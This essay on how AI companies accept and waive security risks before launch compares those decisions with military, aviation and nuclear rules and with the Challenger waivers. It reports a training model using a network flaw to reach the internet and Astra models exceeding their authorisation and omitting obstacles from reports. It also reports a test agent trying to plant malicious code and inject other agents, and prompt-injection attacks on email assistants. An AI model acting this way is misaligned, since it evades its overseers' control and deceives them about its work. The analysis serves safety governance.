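OpenAI treated a pause in training that same month as a separate matter. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It now trains such models without live internet access and has built a system that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

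OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had cited problems with how well the earlier model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about its work. The new model still had trouble telling users about its work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model, called a system card, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Infobae reports that OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

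OpenAI withheld one model partly for misleading reports and launched the next with a related problem open. This doesn't show that the company lowered its standard for launch. Failing to mention an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of one's actions, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have done both much more often. But OpenAI has described the standard only in general terms, so outsiders can't confirm that it stayed the same.

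OpenAI also narrowed access to the cyber functions of GPT-6.2 Astra. In a test on recent flaws in Chrome and V8, the model got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Early versions were also easier to manipulate. In response, OpenAI made the model refuse more requests by default and planned to offer a version with fewer refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that the public version is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

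Jain explained why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but may not have made the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted the day after GPT-6.2's release, says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group sees and who chooses them.

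### Comparing the decisions

These six cases can't show whether AI companies treat dangerous models more strictly than insecure products. The only release that a company withheld was a model that exceeded its instructions, but both model cases come from OpenAI, and all the product cases come from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Any difference might come from the kind of finding, from the company, or from what each company chooses to announce. The cases also can't show that OpenAI is more careful than the other companies, since it launched both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with findings open.

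The contrast between Word and Claude's web tool is easier to explain, because Claude's users can manage without automatic link-following, while drafting from source documents is a large part of what Copilot does in Word. Microsoft had a harder choice, and its two failed fixes don't show that it tried less hard.

The makers of the email assistant are closer to Anthropic's position, since the assistant would still be useful if it couldn't send mail. They have two weeks before launch, more time than Microsoft had left when it changed its plans for Recall. Microsoft announced 11 days before the planned release that Recall would be off by default, then withdrew it from the launch with five days to go.

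## Risk acceptance in weapons, aviation and nuclear power

In most of those six cases, outsiders can't tell who made the decision, or whether anyone had written down beforehand what would stop the launch. The US armed forces, airlines and nuclear plants work under published rules that settle both questions. Engineers wrote these rules for accidents rather than attacks, so some parts suit AI products better than others.

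### How the US military rates a hazard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, is the American military's standard for preventing accidents with its own equipment. (Attacks on its computers are a matter for an authorizing official, as in NIST's framework.) Engineers rate each hazard by how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, then look up the risk level:

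| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million, and a negligible one costs less than $100,000 and causes no lost working days. Among the probability levels, "occasional" means likely to happen sometime in the life of one item, while "remote" means unlikely but possible. The sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist.

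The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, the program manager, whose job is the closest military equivalent to a product owner's, accepts medium and low risks. A program executive officer, who oversees several programs, accepts serious risks. The component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole service such as the Army, accepts high risks.

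Suppose a fuel line on a new army truck can leak onto the exhaust and start a fire that kills the driver. The engineers expect this to happen sometime in the life of a truck. The table shows how changes to the truck would affect who may accept the risk.

| Design | Severity | Probability | Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | Catastrophic | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |
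| Metal shield added | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |
| Shield and automatic extinguisher added | Critical: the driver is badly burned but survives | Remote | Medium | Program manager |
| Fuel line moved away from the exhaust | None | Eliminated | None | Nobody needs to |

Under the standard, engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they should change the design to reduce it, then add protective devices, then warning devices. Signs, procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. Warnings and training, however extensive, can't move a hazard to "eliminated". By this ranking, the start-up warning in Google's Antigravity was among the weakest protections available.

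The program manager can accept a medium risk without asking anyone, and may therefore want a hazard rated medium. The engineers who rate it work for that manager. The program can't redraw the risk matrix to get a medium rating without formal approval. But many ratings depend on judgement, and lowering a hazard's likelihood one step, from "occasional" to "remote", can turn a serious risk into a medium one.

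These rules are still in use, though parts of them are out of date. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition of the standard. As of September 2026, the Department of War (formerly Defense) showed no change to the 2020 instruction in its index, *DoW Issuances*. In the Air Force, however, program executive officers became "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

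### The users' agreement and the stated configuration

Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the equipment's users must formally agree. In *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), an Air Force official explains that users can prevent acceptance because they, unlike the people who buy the equipment, will be exposed to the risk. The representative must be of equivalent rank to the official who accepts the risk, so a general's acceptance needs the agreement of another general or a civilian of similar seniority, who is harder to overrule than a junior officer.

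A program manager who gets a serious risk re-rated as medium also removes the need for the users' formal agreement. The standard still requires the users' representative to take part throughout, so the users have a chance to object to the new rating.

Someone must accept the risk before people are exposed to it, and the acceptance covers a particular configuration of hardware and software. The military keeps a record of that configuration for the life of the system. It may also require separate acceptances for a test, a demonstration and regular service, because different people are exposed each time. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, which sets local safety rules for a test complex, requires staff to assess and accept risks again whenever they modify a system. It also requires a review of even low risks every three years.

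The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) requires one large purchasing centre to keep a database of the high and serious risks that senior officials have accepted, and to open it to safety offices outside the programme, which can then check those decisions. With such a database, an executive could see ten small accepted risks that together create a 40% chance of a breach.

The first difficulty for the email assistant is that the severity scale covers only deaths, injuries, environmental damage and money. A leak of one clinic's medical letters could be rated negligible if it cost less than $100,000, so a company would have to add a category for private information. The $20 million loss assumed earlier, however, would make the leak catastrophic on financial grounds alone.

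The company would not have to settle the argument about probability, because even at a 0.4% success rate the planned launch would produce about 40 leaks a month. The probability is therefore at least "occasional" and the risk is high. The most senior executive responsible for products would make the decision, and a customer representative of similar standing would have to agree.

The product owner could accept a catastrophic risk only if it were "improbable", which generally means a probability below one in a million. Even if that limit applied to each attack rather than to the product's whole life, showing with 95% confidence that the product met it would take about three million independent attacks, all of which fail.

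The military rules require engineers to consider hazards to the public, but the formal agreement comes from the users. Someone who lives beside an air base has no representative of equal rank in the decision. Applying these rules to an AI assistant would leave the same gap for people who write to its users, such as a patient who emails a clinic.

### Flying with something broken

Airliners often take off with broken equipment. Under section 121.628 of the US aviation regulations, an airline may do this only if it has a minimum equipment list approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and follows its conditions. The list specifies which items may be out of order. The FAA publishes a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline then writes its own, which may be stricter but not more lenient.

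An entry in an aircraft's minimum equipment list gives the number of units installed, the number that must work, and any conditions for flying without the rest. For example, an aircraft with two air-conditioning units may be allowed to fly with one if it stays at or below 25,000 feet. Mechanics may have to secure the broken part first, or the pilots may have to follow a different procedure.

Each entry also has a repair deadline. The standard deadlines are 3, 10 and 120 days after the day the crew recorded the fault, but some entries have their own limit. The airline must also consider how faults interact, since two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

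An item that affects airworthiness must work unless somebody has already decided that the aircraft can fly safely without it and put it on the minimum equipment list. Any other fault in such an item grounds the aircraft, so nobody has to foresee every dangerous fault. The FAA can issue a special permit to fly a grounded aircraft to a repair base, normally without passengers. Even if every fault is on the list, a captain can refuse to fly an aircraft they think is unsafe, for example on a stormy night.

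A list for the email assistant might look like this:

| Protection that has failed | What the assistant may still do | Repair deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious messages | Read and summarise mail, but not send it | 10 days |
| Log of the assistant's actions | Summarise mail that the user selects | 3 days |
| Block on outside links and images | Nothing: the protection is not on the list | Before it runs again |

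Such a list would be useful after launch, but it could not authorise the launch as planned. A minimum equipment list is written for an aircraft that met the safety standards with everything working. The assistant leaks mail even when every part works, so the flaw is in its design. When the FAA finds an unsafe flaw in an aircraft type's design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which can require owners to change the aircraft, inspect it or limit how they use it. The closest equivalent for the assistant is a decision not to release it until the company has closed the outbound channels.

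### When a reactor must shut down

Nuclear plants have similar limits for safety equipment. US regulation 10 CFR 50.36 requires a reactor's licence to include "limiting conditions for operation", the lowest levels of equipment function or performance needed to run the plant safely. If the plant no longer meets one, its operators must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy already written into the licence's technical specifications.

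Emergency diesel generators, which power the safety systems if the plant loses grid power, show how this works. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, both generators must be ready while the reactor runs. If one fails, the operators must check the connections to the grid within an hour. Within 24 hours, they must test the second generator or establish that it doesn't have the same fault. They normally have 72 hours to repair the failed one, though some plants have longer. If they miss the deadline, they have six more hours to stop the nuclear reaction and must then cool the reactor down.

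If both generators fail, the operators have two hours to restore one. If the specifications give no remedy for a fault, a general rule requires them to begin preparing for shutdown within an hour. The shift crew doesn't need to persuade an executive that a shutdown is worth the lost electricity, because the company agreed to that loss when it took the licence.

Shutting down a reactor doesn't remove all the danger, because the fuel still produces heat and needs cooling. Plant designers have to make the shut-down reactor safe too. The makers of the email assistant would have the same problem if they planned to fall back to a version that only reads mail. Superhuman's assistant leaked mail while preparing a summary, so the company would have to build the fallback and test it against attacks before relying on it.

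With a tested fallback, the company could write its own limiting conditions. For instance, the assistant might send mail only while two independent controls were working, one that limits the recipients and one that blocks outside links and images. If either failed, software would immediately turn off sending without asking the product owner.

### Which changes need permission

A second nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines when a plant can change its equipment or procedures without asking the regulator. The operator must request a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria.

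The first four questions are whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents or equipment failures already covered in the plant's safety analysis. The next two are whether it could create a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a different result. The seventh is whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the eighth is whether it would depart from the methods used to show that the plant is safe.

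The operator answers these questions itself, which lets it make most minor changes quickly. It must keep a written evaluation that the regulator can inspect and summarise its changes in a report at least every two years. The eight questions date from a 1999 revision. Under a May 2025 executive order, the commission must finish a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, so the details may change.

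The makers of the email assistant could adapt this rule to decide when a new release needs a new risk acceptance:

| Proposed change | Question that matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New colours in the menu | None | The product team releases it |
| Access to ten years of old mail instead of one | Would a leak be worse? | New acceptance |
| Images in summaries | Is there a new way for data to leave? | New acceptance |
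| An easier set of test attacks | Has the method behind the earlier approval changed? | New acceptance |
| A new language model | Could attacks succeed more often? | New acceptance, unless the protection doesn't depend on the model |

The last row gives the product team a good reason to use protections outside the model. If ordinary code blocks every outbound channel, the company can replace the model and retest the block. But if the acceptance is based on how often the old model resisted attacks, that evidence is of little use for the new one.

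### Deciding before the pressure starts

All three regimes require approval from a higher authority as the danger increases. The military does this explicitly through its risk levels. In aviation and nuclear power, staff on duty can handle any fault within the approved limits, but they need the regulator's permission to exceed them. An airline mechanic can defer a minor repair if the list allows it, but even the airline's chief executive cannot waive the requirement for an item that isn't on the list.

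The regimes also set limits before a particular fault occurs. The people who write a minimum equipment list can judge a fault without the pressure of a waiting flight. The makers of the email assistant, however, are deciding two weeks before a launch date that sales staff have promised to customers. If they had agreed six months earlier that the assistant would not send mail while an outsider could control what it sent, the finding would have led directly to a smaller launch.

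The comparison is weaker on independence, because the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approve limits for companies whose profits they don't share, while most AI companies would approve their own. A product owner who can rewrite the limits the day before launch isn't bound by them. The military is closer to an ordinary company, since the same department buys the equipment, uses it and accepts the risk. It compensates by giving users a formal say and allowing only senior officials to accept the worst risks. A company could adopt both rules without waiting for a regulator.

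### Broken parts and determined attackers

The most serious objection to borrowing these rules is that parts fail by chance, whereas attackers look for failures. Suppose a plant takes one of its two backup generators out of service for three days of repairs. If the plant loses grid power once in 30 years on average, the chance of losing it during those three days is about 1 in 3,650. If the other generator fails to start one time in 100, the chance of having neither source of power is about 1 in 365,000. These figures are invented, but plants test their generators regularly and can estimate the real ones, which makes the repairs easier to justify.

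Three days without a working filter could be much worse for the email assistant. At the earlier rate of 10,000 attacks a month, about 1,000 would arrive in that time. They would cause four leaks at a success rate of 0.4% and 800 at 80%. An attacker who learned that the filter was down would probably send more. The company should therefore switch off sending before making the repair, which reverses the usual nuclear sequence. The deadline would then limit how long customers go without a feature rather than how long they are exposed to the attack.

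Backups are also less reliable against attackers. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if they failed independently. But adaptive attacks beat one filter 90% of the time in experiments by Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues, and two such filters would let 81% through even if they failed independently. The nuclear rule about checking the second generator for the same fault is more useful here than the calculation that justifies the repair time, so when a message gets past one filter, the company should immediately try it on the other.

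MIL-STD-882E treats software differently from mechanical parts. The Department of Defense says that the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The standard therefore bases the amount of analysis and testing on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that can cause a catastrophe with no one able to intervene needs the most, including an analysis of its code. If the programme skips any of that work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager must then pay for the work or prepare the case for accepting a high risk.

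This rule is worth borrowing because it stops a team from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. But it would be hard to satisfy for a language model. Engineers can inspect the ordinary code around the model, but no comparable analysis can yet show how the model will respond to every message. A company that followed the rule strictly would have to treat any agent with dangerous powers as high risk unless something outside the model limited what the agent could do. This requirement is close to the earlier rule on when a waiver is unacceptable.

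A confirmation prompt would not easily lower the requirement either. When a person has to complete the software's command, the standard requires less analysis only if the system also has redundant, independent protections against each hazard.

### Weekly releases and smaller harms

Software also changes much faster than an aircraft or a reactor. A team that releases a new version every week would need 52 acceptances a year if each covered only one exact configuration, and the executive would soon be signing them without reading. A screening rule like 10 CFR 50.59 makes the principle workable because only releases that fail the screening need a new acceptance. If one release in ten fails, the executive makes about five decisions a year. The acceptance should describe the features it depends on, such as the block on sending, and automated tests should check them in every release.

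This works only if the company controls its own changes. If it builds an assistant on another company's model, the assistant may behave differently after an update the company didn't request. The company can ask the supplier for a fixed version or for notice of changes. If the supplier offers neither, the company shouldn't rely on the model's past behaviour as a protection.

Most AI failures don't kill anyone, which is a good argument against copying these fields' full risk-acceptance procedures. An error in a meeting summary doesn't need senior approval. But an AI failure can affect many more people than a mechanical one. A worn part usually endangers one aircraft, while an attack on the email assistant may work on a million mailboxes on the same day.

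Stopping software is also much less disruptive. Grounding an aircraft strands its passengers, and shutting down a reactor means buying electricity elsewhere. Switching off the assistant's ability to send mail only means that users have to press "send" themselves. The lower stakes therefore justify fewer signatures but not a slower shutdown, at least where people can easily do the task another way.

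### What the rules cost in delay

DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, criticised program executive offices for slow, risk-averse chains of approval that divided responsibility among many people. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports his description of a chain of authority that runs directly from the program manager to a single accountable portfolio acquisition executive.

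An Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that these executives were responsible for results but didn't directly control essential functions such as staffing, contracting and airworthiness. The complaint resembles the best argument for letting a product owner sign, which is that it is unfair to hold people accountable for delays they can't prevent. But airworthiness staff outside the executive's control have less to gain from declaring an aircraft safe on schedule. Faster staffing and contracting would save time without giving up that protection.

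Rules also have to be kept up to date. The standard's definition of a user representative relies partly on JCIDS, a process for setting military requirements. Another process replaced JCIDS in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Until somebody updates the definition, a programme may have to work out who is entitled to speak for the users.

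The email assistant's figures give a rough idea of when an approval is worth the wait. If a three-month delay costs the company $1 million, a two-week delay costs about $150,000. That is worth paying if the review reduces the chance of a $20 million leak by at least 0.8 percentage points. A review would easily meet this threshold if it changed the planned assistant so that it couldn't leak mail. Waiting two weeks for permission to leave a version number on an error page would not be worth the cost.

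Delay is harder to manage when engineers discover a hazard in equipment already in use. Forbes says that the requirement to accept a risk before exposing anyone to it created an impossible situation for aircraft in service. When engineers identified a new high risk, the Air Force had to get it accepted immediately or ground the whole fleet.

The Air Force addressed this in September 2015 with a temporary acceptance of risk. The program manager had to notify the acquisition executive and the users' commander within 24 hours. That notice allowed flights to continue for a short period, typically several days, unless either objected. During that time the manager notified the units, looked for quick ways to reduce the risk and prepared a fuller request. The manager could also recommend grounding the fleet, but only the commanders who operated the aircraft could order it.

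A similar rule would suit a hospital that found a flaw in software its doctors were using, since switching the software off could hurt patients. It would be a poor rule for the email assistant before launch, because nobody depends on the assistant yet and silence should not count as approval. Even for aircraft, the temporary acceptance could become long-term. The manager could ask for more time to look for a repair, then for an extension, and if the risk could not be reduced further, the final extension could run for the aircraft's remaining life.

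## How repeated waivers become normal

The executive who waived the flaw in the test server gave the engineers nine days to install the patch. Suppose that on the ninth day they are halfway through another set of measurements and ask for nine more. Nobody has attacked the server, the firewall still admits only three computers, and the executive agreed to the same thing last week, so a refusal would seem arbitrary. If every request goes this way, the executive will sign about 40 waivers in a year. Each waiver may be reasonable, but the company will have kept a critical flaw open all year without anyone having proposed it.

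NASA did something similar with the Space Shuttle, and a presidential commission later questioned the people who had signed.

### The O-ring waivers

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in sections. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary one. In December 1982 NASA concluded that the backup might not always work, so a single failure could destroy the shuttle. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

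In February 1984, hot gas eroded the primary rings of two joints on one flight. The designers had expected no erosion. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA relied on that margin of about 5% to accept some erosion on later flights.

On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The secondary ring held, but the gas damaged it too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a "launch constraint" in response. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

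Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row and then for Challenger. He told the commission that he had to check whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. That is a much easier test than Marshall's written one, which was whether the problem would happen again. Under Mulloy's test, every damaged ring widened the range of damage that counted as normal. When a commissioner suggested that NASA had loosened its criteria as the erosion grew, Mulloy agreed that it had for the ring that never sealed.

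NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center. The commission found no mention of this constraint, or of its waivers, in any briefing for a flight readiness review. Headquarters did hear about the erosion, including in a detailed briefing in August 1985 that called the existing design safe to fly. But reports lost detail as they moved up to senior managers. After a cold launch in January 1985, an 18-page analysis warned that low temperatures made leaks past the primary ring more likely. The version for the top-level review was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

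In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing this one, although he and his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Because of that entry, which Mulloy called an error, nobody raised the constraint at the last reviews. Five days later a booster joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

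### Vaughan's explanation

The Rogers Commission gives some support to the view that a manager broke the rules and hid a danger. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring concerns, but the commission replied that the reviews for Challenger's flight had not mentioned them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The book appeared on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, a group notices something it did not expect, studies it by the usual procedures and finds it acceptable. The next time, the group starts from that finding instead of the original expectation. Its members believe they are following the rules, and only an outsider or someone looking back sees how far they have moved. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History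 of Spaceflight* (2006) describes a second part of her account, "structural secrecy", in which information gets lost between layers of an organisation.

Much of the commission's own evidence fits Vaughan's account. It found that the project managers at Marshall believed they had ample margin. In January 1985 Mulloy urgently demanded a full history of the erosion for the next review, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide it. Vaughan's account doesn't excuse the failure to report the constraint to Johnson, but it does imply that replacing Mulloy would not have been enough, because his successor would have inherited the same authority, launch schedule and record of successful flights.

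### Who should own the waivers

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck a wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which includes a chapter written largely by Vaughan, traced the accident partly to how NASA organised its safety work.

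NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but its head lacked direct authority, and safety staff got much of their funding from the programmes they checked. One official at Johnson Space Center held four safety roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. A 1988 committee had already found that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting waivers and tended to justify them by trying to prove the design safe.

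The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". The journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board based this advice on organisations that already worked that way. In SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme to prevent submarine flooding, a manager can't alter a requirement without approval from both the body that sets it and the body that checks compliance, and the Navy grants few waivers. The Navy's reactor programme, which separates the same roles, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force rockets, which the independent Aerospace Corporation verifies before launch, had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets.

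These comparisons are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of independence. The Air Force may also have bought better rockets, and the board chose organisations with good records. A fairer test would include organisations that had an independent authority and still suffered disasters.

NASA created an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. An outside task group concluded that this met the intent of the board's recommendations, because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control (SpaceRef). NASA also set up a centre for independent testing and analysis (NASA, 2004). Some of the reviewers criticized NASA's leaders, writing that their shortcomings had made the return to flight longer and costlier than necessary (SpaceRef). The shuttle then made its last 22 flights without a loss, but that is too few flights to show that the reform worked.

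### What 24 safe flights can prove

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times and come back every time. If each flight had the same chance p of ending in a loss, the chance of 24 safe flights was (1 − p)^24. As with the failed attacks on Claude Code, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

NASA's record of 24 safe shuttle flights was compatible with losing up to about one flight in eight, though the true rate was probably lower. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* reports two fatal accidents in 113 flights, or about 1.8%. That rate is far too dangerous for an airline, but it still gives about a 65% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so NASA's good record was to be expected.

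The calculation also wrongly treats all flights as alike. On the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, the Rogers Commission counted three cases of heat damage to the O-rings. All four flights at 63°F or colder had damage. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, so the warm flights provided almost no evidence about its risk. The night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage and saw no pattern in the temperatures. They would have seen one if they had included the undamaged flights, which were all at 66°F or warmer.

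Suppose the makers of the email assistant launched it as planned and renewed the waiver every quarter. After four quarters without a leak, the same formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance of a leak per quarter. The company can't count all the millions of messages the assistant has read in that time as tests, because only hostile messages test the defence, and it may not know how many of those it received. It may also not know about every leak. A leak is easier to miss than the loss of a shuttle, because a thief who copies a mailbox leaves it looking the same as before.

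### The prediction of a disaster for coding agents

In December 2025, Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies know a language model may not follow its instructions, especially when an attacker is involved, but increasingly let its output trigger serious actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human oversight, and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

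A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within the year. He included himself among the careless, since he gives agents nearly unlimited access to his computer and feels a little safer each time they don't wipe it. The worst case he imagined was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to any software packages its victims can publish.

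Willison had logged no such disaster by mid-September 2026, although some elements of one had appeared. Måløy had shown that an injected instruction can copy itself from one Word document to the next. In July, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It used a second account to vouch for the code and planned a prompt injection against other coding agents. The attempt failed, and no outside attacker had hijacked the agent. The institute had given it internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. In October, Forever Security reported a hostile instruction file on a customer's computer, so someone was attempting real attacks on coding agents.

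Willison admits that he makes this prediction every six months and that it keeps being wrong. A sceptic could fairly object that no outcome would disprove the argument, since a quiet year counts as complacency and a disaster counts as proof. That is a good reason not to treat Rehberger's argument as a forecast, but the argument is still a sound objection to renewing a waiver on the grounds that nothing has happened. Evidence that the defences stop determined attackers would be a much better reason to renew it.

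### When the defences improve

There is some evidence of that kind. All 720 attacks on auto mode failed, as did 6,000 emails to Irarrázaval's agent. In a post that Willison quotes, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 the company's least injectable model yet. The booster joints kept the same basic design from flight to flight, whereas an AI company may replace its model several times a year. If a team renews a waiver because the new model withstood harder attacks than the old one, it is responding to a real change in the risk.

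However, NASA also thought it had improved things between flights. It blamed the April 1985 failure on a leak check done at too low a pressure, which could miss a faulty ring. NASA then doubled the pressure for checks of the nozzle joints, where that ring had failed. But the check could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. After the change, 88% of flights had erosion or leakage in those joints. The higher pressure may well have caught bad rings, but it made the damage to the putty worse. AI companies can make the same mistake if they retest only the attack they have just fixed. Rehberger's attack on auto mode worked in most of his runs only weeks after the 720 failures.

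A company may also cancel out the improvement by expanding the product's use. Suppose the email assistant starts with 5,000 testers, who receive 50 attacks a month, and 4% of the attacks succeed, causing two leaks a month. A better model cuts the success rate to 0.4%, and the company, reassured, opens the assistant to a million mailboxes. These receive 10,000 attacks a month, which cause 40 leaks. The analogy with the shuttle therefore fails only if the defences improve faster than the exposure grows and the attackers adapt, which someone has to check at each renewal.

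### Keeping a waiver temporary

The waiver for the test server could include five safeguards against endless renewal:

| Safeguard | Term in the waiver |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | It ends after nine days |
| Higher signature | Only the chief executive can renew it |
| Count | The request shows how often the company has renewed it and how many other waivers are open |
| Triggers | It ends at once if anyone widens the firewall rule or puts real mail on the server |
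| Separate owner | The head of security owns the rule against launching with critical findings and must agree to each exception |

The case for a separate owner has the best evidence, which comes from the board's comparisons and from NASA's experience with a safety office that was independent mostly in name. The owner needs a budget that the product team doesn't control. A head of security has little to gain from agreeing to a waiver, so the product team also needs someone to appeal to.

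The case for requiring more senior approval is weaker. The Rogers Commission thought that the people who approved Challenger's launch would very probably have refused if they had known all the facts. But NASA headquarters had signed the 1983 waiver, and it did not stop the flights after the August 1985 briefing. A senior person can break the habit of renewing waivers only if the people requesting one explain what has changed since the last waiver and report any disagreement among the engineers.

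Expiry dates, which Microsoft recommends for its exceptions, were not enough at NASA. Mulloy had to reconsider the constraint before every flight, so his waiver in effect expired six times in about six months, and he renewed it each time. An expiry date is still worth having, but it should come with a rule that the old reasons alone cannot justify a renewal.

Triggers are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they work. If NASA had written in 1984 that flights would stop once erosion exceeded the predicted 0.090 inches, the damage found in June 1985 would have grounded the shuttle seven months before Challenger's launch. Managers might have rewritten the limit instead, but they would at least have had to do it openly. Thiokol's engineers did propose a limit, 53°F, but only on the night before the launch, and their managers withdrew it within hours.

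The case for counting waivers also rests mainly on common sense. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, reviewers complained in 1999 that NASA tracked its waivers poorly, but that doesn't prove better tracking would have saved Columbia. A count can do harm if managers treat a lower number as an achievement. Marshall's drive to clear old problems led to a request to close the O-ring problem while engineers were still trying to solve it. The company should therefore count a waiver as open until someone other than the product team has confirmed the repair.
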